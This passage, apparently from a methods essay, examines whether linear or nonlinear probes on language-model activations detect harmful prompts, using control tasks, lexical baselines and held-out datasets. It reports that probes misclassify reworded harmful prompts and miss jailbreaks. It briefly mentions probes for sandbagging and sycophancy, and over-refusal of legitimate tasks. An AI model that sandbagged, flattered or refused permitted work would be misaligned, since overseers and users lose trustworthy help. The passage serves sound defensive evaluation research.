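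The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word. It can apply what it has learned to new sentences because words recur. If a share $c$ of the test words also appeared in training, and guessing succeeds with probability $g$ on the rest, the highest accuracy to expect is

$$c+(1-c)\,g .$$

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, with about 40,000 training sentences:

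| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the ordinary linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Because the MLP could memorise so much more, its lead on the real tags is no evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so using a linear probe doesn't guarantee that the accuracy reflects only what the model has encoded.

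The usual ways of preventing overfitting don't necessarily make a probe selective. Dropout, the most popular one in probing studies at the time, slightly lowered the large MLP's selectivity, to 4.1. Fewer hidden units, stronger weight decay and less training data all raised selectivity at some settings. This matters for the comparisons on harmful prompts because researchers choose a probe's settings by its validation score, and memorising facts about words also raises that score when the same words appear in the validation data.

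Hewitt and Liang also found that the MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns, but often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. They suspected that it had combined a cue for plurals with a cue for proper names, which a linear probe is less able to do. A harmfulness probe could combine "kill" and "Python" in a similar way.

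Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its task. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task gave each word one of three arbitrary rules: always choose itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. A bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and an MLP 92.3%, but the MLP scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang then chose settings that favoured selectivity. With these, the MLP scored 90.5% and the bilinear probe 91.0%, but an MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%. They concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract all of ELMo's information about sentence structure. This is plausible but not certain, because the larger MLP was less selective than the bilinear probe (3.0 against 7.9).

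### Why random labels for whole prompts don't work

Accuracy on held-out prompts can't measure a harmfulness probe's capacity if the control task labels each prompt by coin toss. This is the obvious control task because a harmfulness probe usually makes one decision per prompt. However, the held-out labels come from new tosses, unrelated to the training data, so every probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, however many parameters it has.

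*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example that does not involve harmful prompts. Jiang trained small models to track simple quantities, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply a series of brackets is nested. For the control, Jiang shuffled the labels so that each sequence received those of another. Over ten shuffles and three trained models, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% for parity and between 24.15% and 24.32% for bracket depth. Always guessing the most common depth at each position would score 24.23%. Probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97% on parity and 100% on bracket depth.

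Jiang presents this as a selectivity test like Hewitt and Liang's, but the random labels aren't tied to anything that recurs. If both probes score 50% on the control, subtracting 50 from each accuracy leaves the gap between them unchanged. The test therefore can't help explain another of Jiang's results, in which an MLP probe beat a linear one by about 6 points on bracket depth at the first layer of a Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer). Jiang takes such gaps as a sign of partly nonlinear encodings that later layers make linear. That may be right, but accuracy on the shuffled labels would have stayed at the baseline even if the MLP's lead came from capacity alone.

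When labels are assigned by coin toss, accuracy on the training prompts depends on a probe's capacity, but it often doesn't distinguish a linear probe from an MLP. With a few thousand prompts or fewer, both would usually fit the labels perfectly. With a much larger dataset, the MLP would fit more of them, but this would only measure its ability to memorise individual prompts, which doesn't help with new ones. Control tasks measure a probe's ability to memorise facts that carry over to new prompts, which could produce a gap on a test set.

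Random binary labels can reveal a leak between the training and test data. Many rows of BeaverTails share a prompt. If a researcher gives each distinct prompt one random label and then splits the data by row, a probe can score well above 50% on the test set by recognising prompts it saw in training. If an MLP scores higher than a linear probe on this task, the difference shows how much the faulty split favours the MLP.

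### Labels that recur across prompts

To apply Hewitt and Liang's method to prompts, a researcher has to attach the arbitrary label to something that many prompts share, such as the main verb. The researcher records each prompt's main verb, using a parser or a language model, then tosses a coin for each distinct verb. If "write" comes up heads and "bypass" tails, every prompt with "write" gets label 1 and every prompt with "bypass" gets label 0, regardless of harm. Both probes train on these labels with the same activations, data split and hyperparameter search as in the real task. The test prompts should contain mostly verbs that appear in the training prompts, but no copies or paraphrases of training requests.

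A few verbs, such as "write" and "explain", probably account for a large share of any set of prompts. The coin toss for "write" could therefore make one label much more common than the other, or make the random labels resemble the harmfulness labels by chance. Repeating the experiment with several sets of coin tosses shows how much the result depends on chance. Reporting the score from always guessing the more common label also helps.

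The control task could also assign random labels by prompt topic, but this may be too easy. With only a few topics, such as the harm categories in BeaverTails, a linear probe can separate their average activations however the coin tosses label them. If the model represents topics clearly, both probes will score close to the maximum, and the control won't show which has more capacity. Hewitt and Liang's task was harder because a newspaper's vocabulary contains many thousands of words.

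Pairs of words give a more demanding test. Suppose the prompts combine 100 verbs with 100 objects, and the researcher tosses a coin for each of the 10,000 pairs. If the model represents a request by adding one vector for the verb and another for the object, a linear probe's score is

$$s(\text{verb},\text{object})=f(\text{verb})+g(\text{object}),$$

with the constant absorbed into $f$. The probe has at most 199 independent numbers to adjust, far too few for 10,000 arbitrary labels. An MLP could learn many more of them. This control measures how well a probe can memorise combinations such as "kill" with "process", which is the shortcut that most favours a nonlinear probe. Each pair has to occur in both training and test prompts, so the dataset must be large.

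Researchers should choose a control based on which shortcut they suspect, because a probe that can't memorise verbs might still memorise names or the style of a particular dataset.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains probes on 10,000 prompts and tests them on 2,000, half of them harmful. Suppose also that 95% of the test prompts have a main verb that also appears in the training prompts. The highest expected accuracy on the control task is then $0.95+0.05\times0.5$, or 97.5%.

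| | Linear probe | MLP, 256 hidden units | MLP, 8 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness labels | 90% | 93% | 92% |
| Random verb labels | 66% | 88% | 70% |
| Selectivity | 24 | 5 | 22 |

The large MLP's accuracy is 3 points higher than the other probe's, a difference of 60 prompts, but its selectivity is 19 points lower. It memorises verbs so well that this could explain its whole lead in accuracy, but comparing these two probes can't show whether it does.

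The small MLP is only 4 points better than the linear probe at memorising verbs, yet it beats the linear probe by 2 points on harmfulness, compared with 3 for the large MLP. Memorised verbs are therefore unlikely to explain most of the large MLP's lead, although some other shortcut could. If the small MLP had scored 90% on harmfulness, the lead would have depended on the large MLP's extra capacity, and memorising would be a more likely explanation.

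A brief search found no study that reports selectivity for probes on harmful prompts, though one may well exist. Weng and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang when introducing their linear probe for harmfulness, but judge it by its AUROC. A probe with a high AUROC can separate harmful from harmless prompts, but it might also be able to separate arbitrary groups of prompts nearly as well.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a different kind of control. It tested a linear harm probe for Falcon-Mamba 7B on harmful and benign prompts with matched sentence structure and wording. A probe given only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these prompts, close to chance, while the harm probe still separated the two classes. The harm probe's success is therefore unlikely to come from the surface cues that the matching removed, but this control doesn't measure any probe's capacity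 to memorise.

### The linear separability gap

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, turned the comparison of selectivities into a single number, the linear separability gap. At layer $\ell$ it is

$$\text{Gap}_\ell=\text{Sel}_\ell^{\text{MLP}}-\text{Sel}_\ell^{\text{linear}} .$$

In the worked example, the gap is −19 for the large MLP and −2 for the small one.

Li and Subramani studied 25 language models and text in six languages. At each layer they trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units on the activation of a single word. One task was to identify the word's lexeme, or base form ("walk" for "walked"), and the other its inflection, such as plural or past tense. For the control, they gave each distinct word form a random class.

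The linear probe's selectivity can depend strongly on the layer. The table gives the English results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. The control column is calculated as accuracy minus selectivity.

| Depth in the model | Inflection, accuracy | Inflection, control | Inflection, selectivity | Lexeme, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 91.2 | 87.1 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| One quarter | 97.1 | 45.5 | 51.6 | 13.2 |
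| Halfway | 97.4 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 14.6 |
| Three quarters | 97.6 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
| End | 96.2 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 11.7 |

Accuracy on inflection changes by only about 6 points, but control accuracy falls by more than 40 points over the first quarter of the model. At the start, the activation still identifies the word so clearly that a linear probe can learn almost any label for it. A harmfulness probe at an early layer might likewise do well just by recognising words. The start of the model is an extreme case, and in some other models the drop in control accuracy is much smaller.

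Averaged over models and languages, the linear separability gap was negative in early, middle and late layers for both tasks. For lexemes, the MLP was usually somewhat more accurate than the linear probe, but its advantage was larger on the control task. For inflection, the gap varied much more and was sometimes close to zero. In Turkish, however, the gap was positive in several model families, especially for lexemes.

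Li and Subramani interpret a negative gap as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. Rearranging the definition shows why this goes too far:

$$\text{Gap}=(\text{MLP's lead on the real task})-(\text{MLP's lead on the control task}).$$

The gap is negative whenever the MLP improves on the linear probe by more on the control task than on the real one. If the linear probe is already 97% accurate on the real task, the MLP can gain at most 3 points there, but it may be able to gain 40 or 50 on the control task. The gap is then almost certain to be negative, even if the MLP's small lead on the real task comes entirely from nonlinear structure in the activations. The small MLP in the worked example has a negative gap, although memorising probably explains little of its lead on the real task.

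This may also help explain the Turkish results. Accuracy on Turkish lexemes fell from about 95% in the early layers to about 25% in the late ones, which left the MLP far more room to improve on the real task.

Another problem with the lexeme task is that a word's form largely determines its base form, so a probe can solve much of the real task by recognising words, as in the control. Selectivity would be low even if both probes were reading exactly what the model encodes. The same would happen with harmfulness if a prompt's main verb nearly determined its label. Low selectivity would then be a reason to find better prompts before comparing the probes.

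### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. If control accuracy measured only the probe, the two models should have given similar scores.

| Model and probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
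|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Random GPT-2, linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Random GPT-2, MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the MLP when the language model's weights were random. A probe can memorise a label for each word only if the activation identifies the word, and the trained model's activations made words easier to identify.

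The objection matters most when researchers compare selectivity across layers or models. The linear probe for Llama 3 became far more selective over the first quarter of the model because the words became harder to recognise, not because the probe's design changed. Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to compare layers for this reason. A linear probe had slightly lower part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy might come from easier access to each word's identity.

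Comparing two probes on the same activations avoids much of the problem, because both have the same information available. But the difference in their control accuracy can still reflect more than their difference in capacity. If the model stores the verb's identity in a form that a linear probe can't read well, the MLP's higher control accuracy partly reflects a nonlinear encoding of verbs. That higher accuracy is still a warning about a harmfulness probe, since an MLP that can read the verb can use it as a shortcut.

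### Untrained and differently trained models

Probing a model with random weights is another check, because such a model has learned nothing about harm. Any success must come from the words in the prompts, the architecture or the probe. If an MLP beats a linear probe by as much on the random model as on the trained one, the MLP's advantage need not reflect anything the trained model learned.

Hewitt and Liang's results show why this baseline is useful. Their untrained network kept ELMo's trained vectors for individual words but combined them across the sentence with random weights. Their simple probe was linear for parts of speech and bilinear for grammatical links.

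| Task and activations | Simple probe | MLP | MLP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, untrained network | 96.3 | 97.1 | 0.8 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 0.1 |
| Parts of speech, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 0.4 |
| Grammatical links, untrained network | 79.9 | 86.5 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, ELMo layer 1 | 89.7 | 92.5 | 2.8 |
| Grammatical links, ELMo layer 2 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 5.0 |

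On both tasks, the MLP's lead was largest on the network that had learned nothing from context, so its 5-point lead on ELMo's second layer doesn't by itself show that ELMo encodes grammatical links nonlinearly. The leads aren't perfectly comparable, because the simple probes left more room for improvement on the untrained network.

The same test would be easy to run for harmful prompts. If a probe receives the average of all token activations, an untrained model may give it something close to a list of the words in the prompt. A linear probe on this average in effect scores each token separately, so at the embedding layer it gives each word its own weight, much as a bag-of-words classifier does. An MLP probe can also combine words, so its lead over the linear probe on the untrained model's activations indicates how much it gains from word combinations alone.

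Jiang used a stricter version of this idea, comparing models that had learned different tasks. All the models received strings containing two types of bracket. Some learned to predict the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, while others learned to predict only how deeply the brackets were nested. Jiang then probed both groups for the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, using test cases where counting brackets or looking at the last few didn't help.

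A linear probe for bracket type, applied at the third of four layers, scored 96.1% on transformers trained to predict the type, and an MLP scored 96.9%. On transformers trained only to distinguish two levels of depth, the linear probe scored 56.0% and the MLP 52.5%, where chance is 50%. If the MLP could compute the bracket type without the model's help, it should have scored well on both groups. It did so only when the model had already computed the type, so its high score depended on information in the activations.

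An equivalent experiment on harmfulness would need a model that represents the meaning of ordinary requests but doesn't represent harm. Base models don't qualify, because linear probes detect harmful prompts well even in models without safety training. The only remaining option is the randomly initialised model, but it differs from a chat model in far more than whether it represents harm.

Controls are just as important when testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds. A common test is to erase the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model performs worse. Jiang's main finding is that erasure usually leaves the information in place. After erasing one direction, Jiang trained new probes on the altered activations, and in 58 of 60 cases their accuracy was within 2 points of the original. This can happen if a model stores the same value $y$ in two coordinates,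 as $(y,y)$. Erasing the first disables a probe that relied on it, but a new probe can read the second.

Jiang therefore kept erasing directions until new probes fell to chance accuracy or the process reached a limit, then compared the effect with that of erasing the same number of random directions. For parity and a task about reordering three objects, erasing one direction had removed at most 5% of the models' above-chance accuracy. The longer erasure removed 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while erasing random directions removed less than 4%. The method only targets information that a linear probe can read, so an MLP might still recover some of the remaining information.

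### The case for the best-performing probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the idea that researchers should prefer a weaker probe. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations contain about a label, so they favour the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

The argument rests on an inequality. Let the loss of a probe be the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label on new prompts. Then

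$$I(Y;H)\ \ge\ \text{entropy of }Y-\text{loss},$$

where $I(Y;H)$ is the information that the activations $H$ contain about the label $Y$. If half the prompts are harmful, the entropy of the label is 1 bit. Suppose a linear probe has a loss of 0.40 bits and an MLP 0.30 (invented numbers). The linear probe shows that the activations contain at least 0.60 bits about harmfulness, and the MLP shows that they contain at least 0.70. Both statements are true, but the second is closer to the full amount. Choosing the linear probe because it is more selective would only produce a worse estimate.

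This is a good argument about the amount of information, but it doesn't address the form in which the model stores it. Because a powerful enough probe might recover nearly all of the information from an early layer, the result could reflect the prompts more than the model. A researcher has to restrict the probe to find out whether the model has made harmfulness easy to read.

A developer who only wants an accurate detector has less reason to care about selectivity, because memorised facts about words are useful to a filter for as long as they hold. The developer's main concern is whether those facts still hold for the prompts that users and attackers send, which a control task can't show.

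### Description length and learning curves

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for both accuracy and the effort of learning. Barez and colleagues explain that it measures how easily a probe can extract a property, rather than whether it can.

In one thought experiment, two people have the same activations, but only one has the harmfulness labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes 1 bit. With a probe that predicts the labels well, the sender can use a code that uses fewer bits for labels the probe rates as more likely. A label to which the probe gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits.

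The receiver needs the probe too, and sending its weights would be expensive. One solution is to send the labels in blocks. The first block goes without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and they repeat this until all the labels have arrived. If the blocks end at prompts $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_K$, and $q_k$ is the probe trained on the first $n_k$ prompts, the total length for a binary label is

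$$L=n_1+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\ \sum_{i=n_k+1}^{n_{k+1}}-\log_2 q_k(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well pays for this in the early blocks. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Prompts in the block | Prompts used for training | Linear, bits per label | MLP, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
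| 401–800 | 400 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| **Total** | | **780 bits** | **810 bits** |

Both probes compress the labels to about half of the 1,600 bits they would otherwise need. The MLP predicts better by the end, but its total code is longer because it learned more slowly. By this measure, the linear probe better describes how the labels relate to the activations.

More data can reverse the result. If the linear probe uses 0.39 bits for each of another 1,600 prompts and the MLP uses 0.30, the totals become 1,404 and 1,290 bits, so the MLP now has the shorter description length. Researchers comparing description lengths should therefore use the same prompts in the same blocks, and report how the totals change as the dataset grows.

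The columns of bits per label are learning curves, which show how a probe improves with more training data and are often more informative than the total. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set to 10% and then 1% of its original size, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary facts. For parts of speech, the smaller sets made the probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. For grammatical links, the smaller sets lowered accuracy considerably, so the method doesn't work for every task.

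Learning curves can also distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman (2018), in which part-of-speech probes with plenty of training data did almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. With less data, the probes did clearly better on the trained network.

For harmful prompts, a researcher could train linear and MLP probes on 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 requests, retuning both at each size so that the MLP isn't under-regularised on the small sets. If the MLP already outperforms the linear probe on the small sets and its lead stays about the same, that lead probably doesn't depend on a long list of memorised words. A growing lead is harder to interpret, because the MLP may be memorising more words or gradually learning a complicated boundary that the model uses. Running the verb control at the same four sizes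 would help distinguish these cases. If the MLP's lead on harmfulness grows only where its lead on random verb labels also grows, memorising becomes the more likely explanation.

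## Testing for surface wording and for unfamiliar prompts

A probe can pass a control task and still detect only vocabulary. Suppose a model's activations have one direction for alarming words such as "bomb", "steal" and "poison". A linear probe that measures only this direction will separate most harmful prompts from harmless ones, because harmful prompts contain more of these words. It will do badly on the control task's random verb labels, because random labelling puts about half of the alarming verbs in each class. Its selectivity is therefore high, even though it has learned only which words tend to accompany harm. The control task shows only that the probe can't memorise a long list of unrelated facts about words, and this probe needs just one such fact to separate most of the prompts.

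Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, draws the same conclusion about detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, where the label marks which of two sets a text came from. Braun argues that such a probe needs two controls, a task with random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences between the sets. Harmfulness labels often mark the source of a text too, since many researchers take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. But Braun also wants sets that nobody could tell apart from their text alone. Harmful and harmless prompts can't meet that condition, because people judge harmfulness from the text. Researchers can only try to remove the differences in wording that are unrelated to harm.

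### Comparing a probe with word counts

A lexical baseline is a classifier trained on the same prompts and labels as the probe, but with only the words as input. One of the simplest is naive Bayes, which scores a prompt by

$$s=\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}+\sum_{w} n_w\,\log\frac{P(w\mid \text{harmful})}{P(w\mid \text{harmless})},$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the prompt. Every word adds a fixed amount, whatever its neighbours are. An n-gram version also counts short sequences of words.

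*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared naive Bayes with probes on the last token's activation in the last layer. Each comparison combined one harmful collection of prompts with one harmless collection and tested on a random 20% of the prompts. The probes always scored above 98%. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations. The probes may have detected more than wording, but these prompts were too easy to classify by wording alone for the comparison to show it.

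A comparison of linear and nonlinear probes needs both a linear and a nonlinear lexical baseline. An MLP trained on word counts can use combinations of words, just as an MLP probe can. If an MLP beats logistic regression by three points on both word counts and activations, word combinations could explain the whole gap between the probes.

Comparison with a lexical baseline can also support a probe. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small models factual questions and trained linear probes to predict, just before the reply, whether a model would refuse or confidently give a wrong answer. The probe beat the strongest of four baselines built from the questions by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3 1.7B and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, within the variation between folds of the data. Another probe on Qwen3 predicted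 with 98.2% accuracy whether a question was about events after the model's training data ended, but text features alone reached 95.2%, largely because nearly all such questions name a year.

Qwen3 refused only questions about events after its training data ended, so these refusals have nothing to do with harm. They nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and Kazei concludes that the probe mostly detects that the model is about to begin this way. The result doesn't show that a harmfulness probe would also beat its lexical baseline. A refusal label describes the model's own decision, so the activations just before the reply must contain some trace of it, but they don't have to contain any trace of whether the prompt is harmful.

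High accuracy in the first layer suggests that a probe may be detecting surface wording, because the model has barely begun to process the prompt there. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B: correct refusals of harmful instructions, and mistaken refusals of legitimate tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas. A linear probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly from the first layer on. Maskey, Dras and Naseem suggest that the probe may have detected surface differences, because the harmful instructions use different words and the texts come from different datasets. A probe that separated mistaken refusals from tasks the model answered improved more gradually across the layers and was most accurate in the middle ones.

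Wang and colleagues found the same warning sign. Their first-layer probes already reached 94% to 98% on familiar data, compared with more than 99% for last-layer probes.

### Prompts that share their words

Researchers can make word counts useless for detection by writing harmful and harmless prompts with the same words. For example, "How do I poison rats without harming people?" is a harmless question about pest control, while "How do I poison people without harming rats?" is a harmful prompt made of the same words. Any classifier that uses only word counts gives both prompts the same score. If every harmful prompt in a test set has a harmless partner like this, the two classes have identical sets of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

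If two prompts contain the same tokens in a different order, the average of the tokens' starting vectors is the same for both, so neither a linear probe nor an MLP can separate them from that average. Pairs that share only their alarming words, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", are a weaker test because an MLP can still succeed on them by learning which words go together.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used pairs of this weaker kind. It trained linear probes on XSTest and tested them on a type of prompt left out of training, in both its safe and unsafe versions. The text-only classifiers used single words, word pairs, prompt length, or sequences of three to five characters. The character classifier did best, with an AUROC of 0.728, while length alone scored 0.508.

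The study then trained classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmful-sounding benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
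| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text-only classifier in all eight rounds of testing. On OR-Bench, the lead fell to 0.03 for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen2.5 14B, though it stayed at 0.20 for the largest model. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, but they flagged harmless requests on alarming subjects much more often. On distilled versions of the models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts.

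Even the clear lead on XSTest may come partly from the meaning of individual words. If "person" appears in the training prompts but "passenger" doesn't, a probe still has some information about "passenger", unlike a word counter, because a language model gives related words similar activations. The probe can therefore generalise from one human target to another without detecting whether the request as a whole is harmful. Logistic regression on the average of the tokens' input embeddings would be a useful additional baseline, because it captures similarities between words but ignores their order.

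Probes trained on ordinary prompt collections do worse on XSTest. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The training data contained no harmless prompts written to include alarming words, so training did little to keep the probes from treating those words as signs of harm.

Pairs can also improve the training data. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a linear probe on pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary. In a preliminary pilot, this made the probe substantially more robust on such pairs than standard training did. A nonlinear probe that outperforms a conventionally trained linear probe should therefore also be compared with a linear probe trained on pairs, because better training data may be enough for a linear probe to match it.

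### Removing the telltale words

Another test removes the words that best predict the label and measures how far the probe's score falls. *The Illusion of Intent* applied this test to linear probes on several language models, and the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that the probes had relied on surface wording.

An AUROC below 0.10 means that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one less than 10% of the time. A probe that had lost all useful information would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Reversing the sign of this probe's score would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the probe still separated harmful from harmless altered prompts but ranked them in the wrong order.

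One possible cause is that a linear probe's score is a sum, and the probe is trained only to get the total right, so each part need not have the correct sign. Suppose the alarming words in a typical harmful prompt contribute +6 and the rest contributes −4, for a total of +2. A typical harmless prompt has no alarming words and scores −2, so the probe separates the classes perfectly. Without the alarming words, the harmful prompt scores −4 and the harmless one still scores −2, so the ranking reverses.

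The method of removal could also reverse the ranking. If the removed words include strong signs of both harm and harmlessness, removing them lowers the scores of harmful prompts and raises those of harmless ones. Harmful prompts may also lose more words and end up shorter or less grammatical, and the probe may give such prompts low scores. Some labels may also be wrong after removal, since "How do I build a bomb?" is no longer a harmful request without "bomb". But wrong labels alone wouldn't explain the reversal, because if the altered prompts were all harmless and otherwise alike, even a perfect detector of harm would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

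A few more measurements could distinguish these causes. The average score of each class before and after the removal would show which class's scores changed. Removing the same number of random words would measure the effect of damaging the sentences. A new linear probe trained on the altered prompts would show whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. *The Illusion of Intent* tested only linear probes, so an MLP probe should be added to the comparison to see whether a nonlinear probe keeps the right ranking or also reverses it.

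Smaller losses are expected when a probe simply has less evidence. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested linear probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The study did not test harmful prompts or compare linear with nonlinear probes.

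Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned the style of the instructions.

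Most prompts here stayed on the harmful side, which seems to conflict with *The Illusion of Intent*, where harmful prompts fell to the bottom of the ranking once their telltale words were removed. The probes in the two studies may have relied on different cues, since a probe learns whatever separates its training collections. GPT-4o was also told to choose replacements that sound like the originals, and phrases such as "make a bread" are unnatural enough to affect the activations. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would be a useful further test. If the probes classified those as harmless too, style would clearly outweigh content.

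### Holding out whole datasets

A random test set comes from the same collections as the training prompts, so a probe can score well by relying on quirks of a collection that predict its label. Holding out whole collections prevents this. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, then tested them on three collections left out of training. These are some of their results, in per cent.

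| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, familiar data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
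| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 11.0 |

A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these failures. In 9 of the 14 combinations that the researchers tested, the probe did worse than guessing at that threshold, flagging a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts.

The form of the prompts is a likely explanation. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca contains largely instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe can separate the two almost perfectly by classifying questions as harmful. AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly instructions, so this probe classifies them as harmless, like Alpaca. Dolly includes many harmless questions, and the probe flags some of them.

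When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. The probes' failure therefore doesn't show that the models lack information about harm. The probes were trained on only one harmful and one harmless collection, so they had no way to separate harm from the other differences between the two.

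More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. Each dataset in turn served as the test set for a probe trained on all the others. For logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On individual datasets, accuracy fell by as much as 25 points.

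Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so features that reveal a prompt's source often reveal its label. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the raw activations with 89% accuracy. The usual remedies, such as reweighting the examples or projecting out the directions that identify datasets, did not close the gap. The token at which the probe worked better also differed between some datasets. On HarmBench, the probe scored 65% at the end of the chat template and 43% at the end of the user's message. On a dataset of email attacks, it scored 29% and 71%, respectively.

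Fomin also lists a two-layer MLP with 512 hidden units among the classifiers, but the headline scores are for logistic regression. They show how much a linear probe's performance can drop on new datasets, but not whether an MLP's would drop more.

A probe tested in this way has a mixed record against other detectors. *Looking Inside*, a post by Zenity Labs, the security company behind Fomin's study, compares the logistic-regression probe with Llama Guard 3. At a threshold that flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 64.7% of direct harmful requests and 59.5% of jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts and caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests and 28.9% of jailbreaks. The probe did worse than Llama Guard 3 on direct harmful requests, the task on which many studies report near-perfect accuracy.

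### Linear and nonlinear probes under distribution shift

If a nonlinear probe relies more on the quirks of its training data, its lead should shrink on unfamiliar prompts. For any pair of probes,

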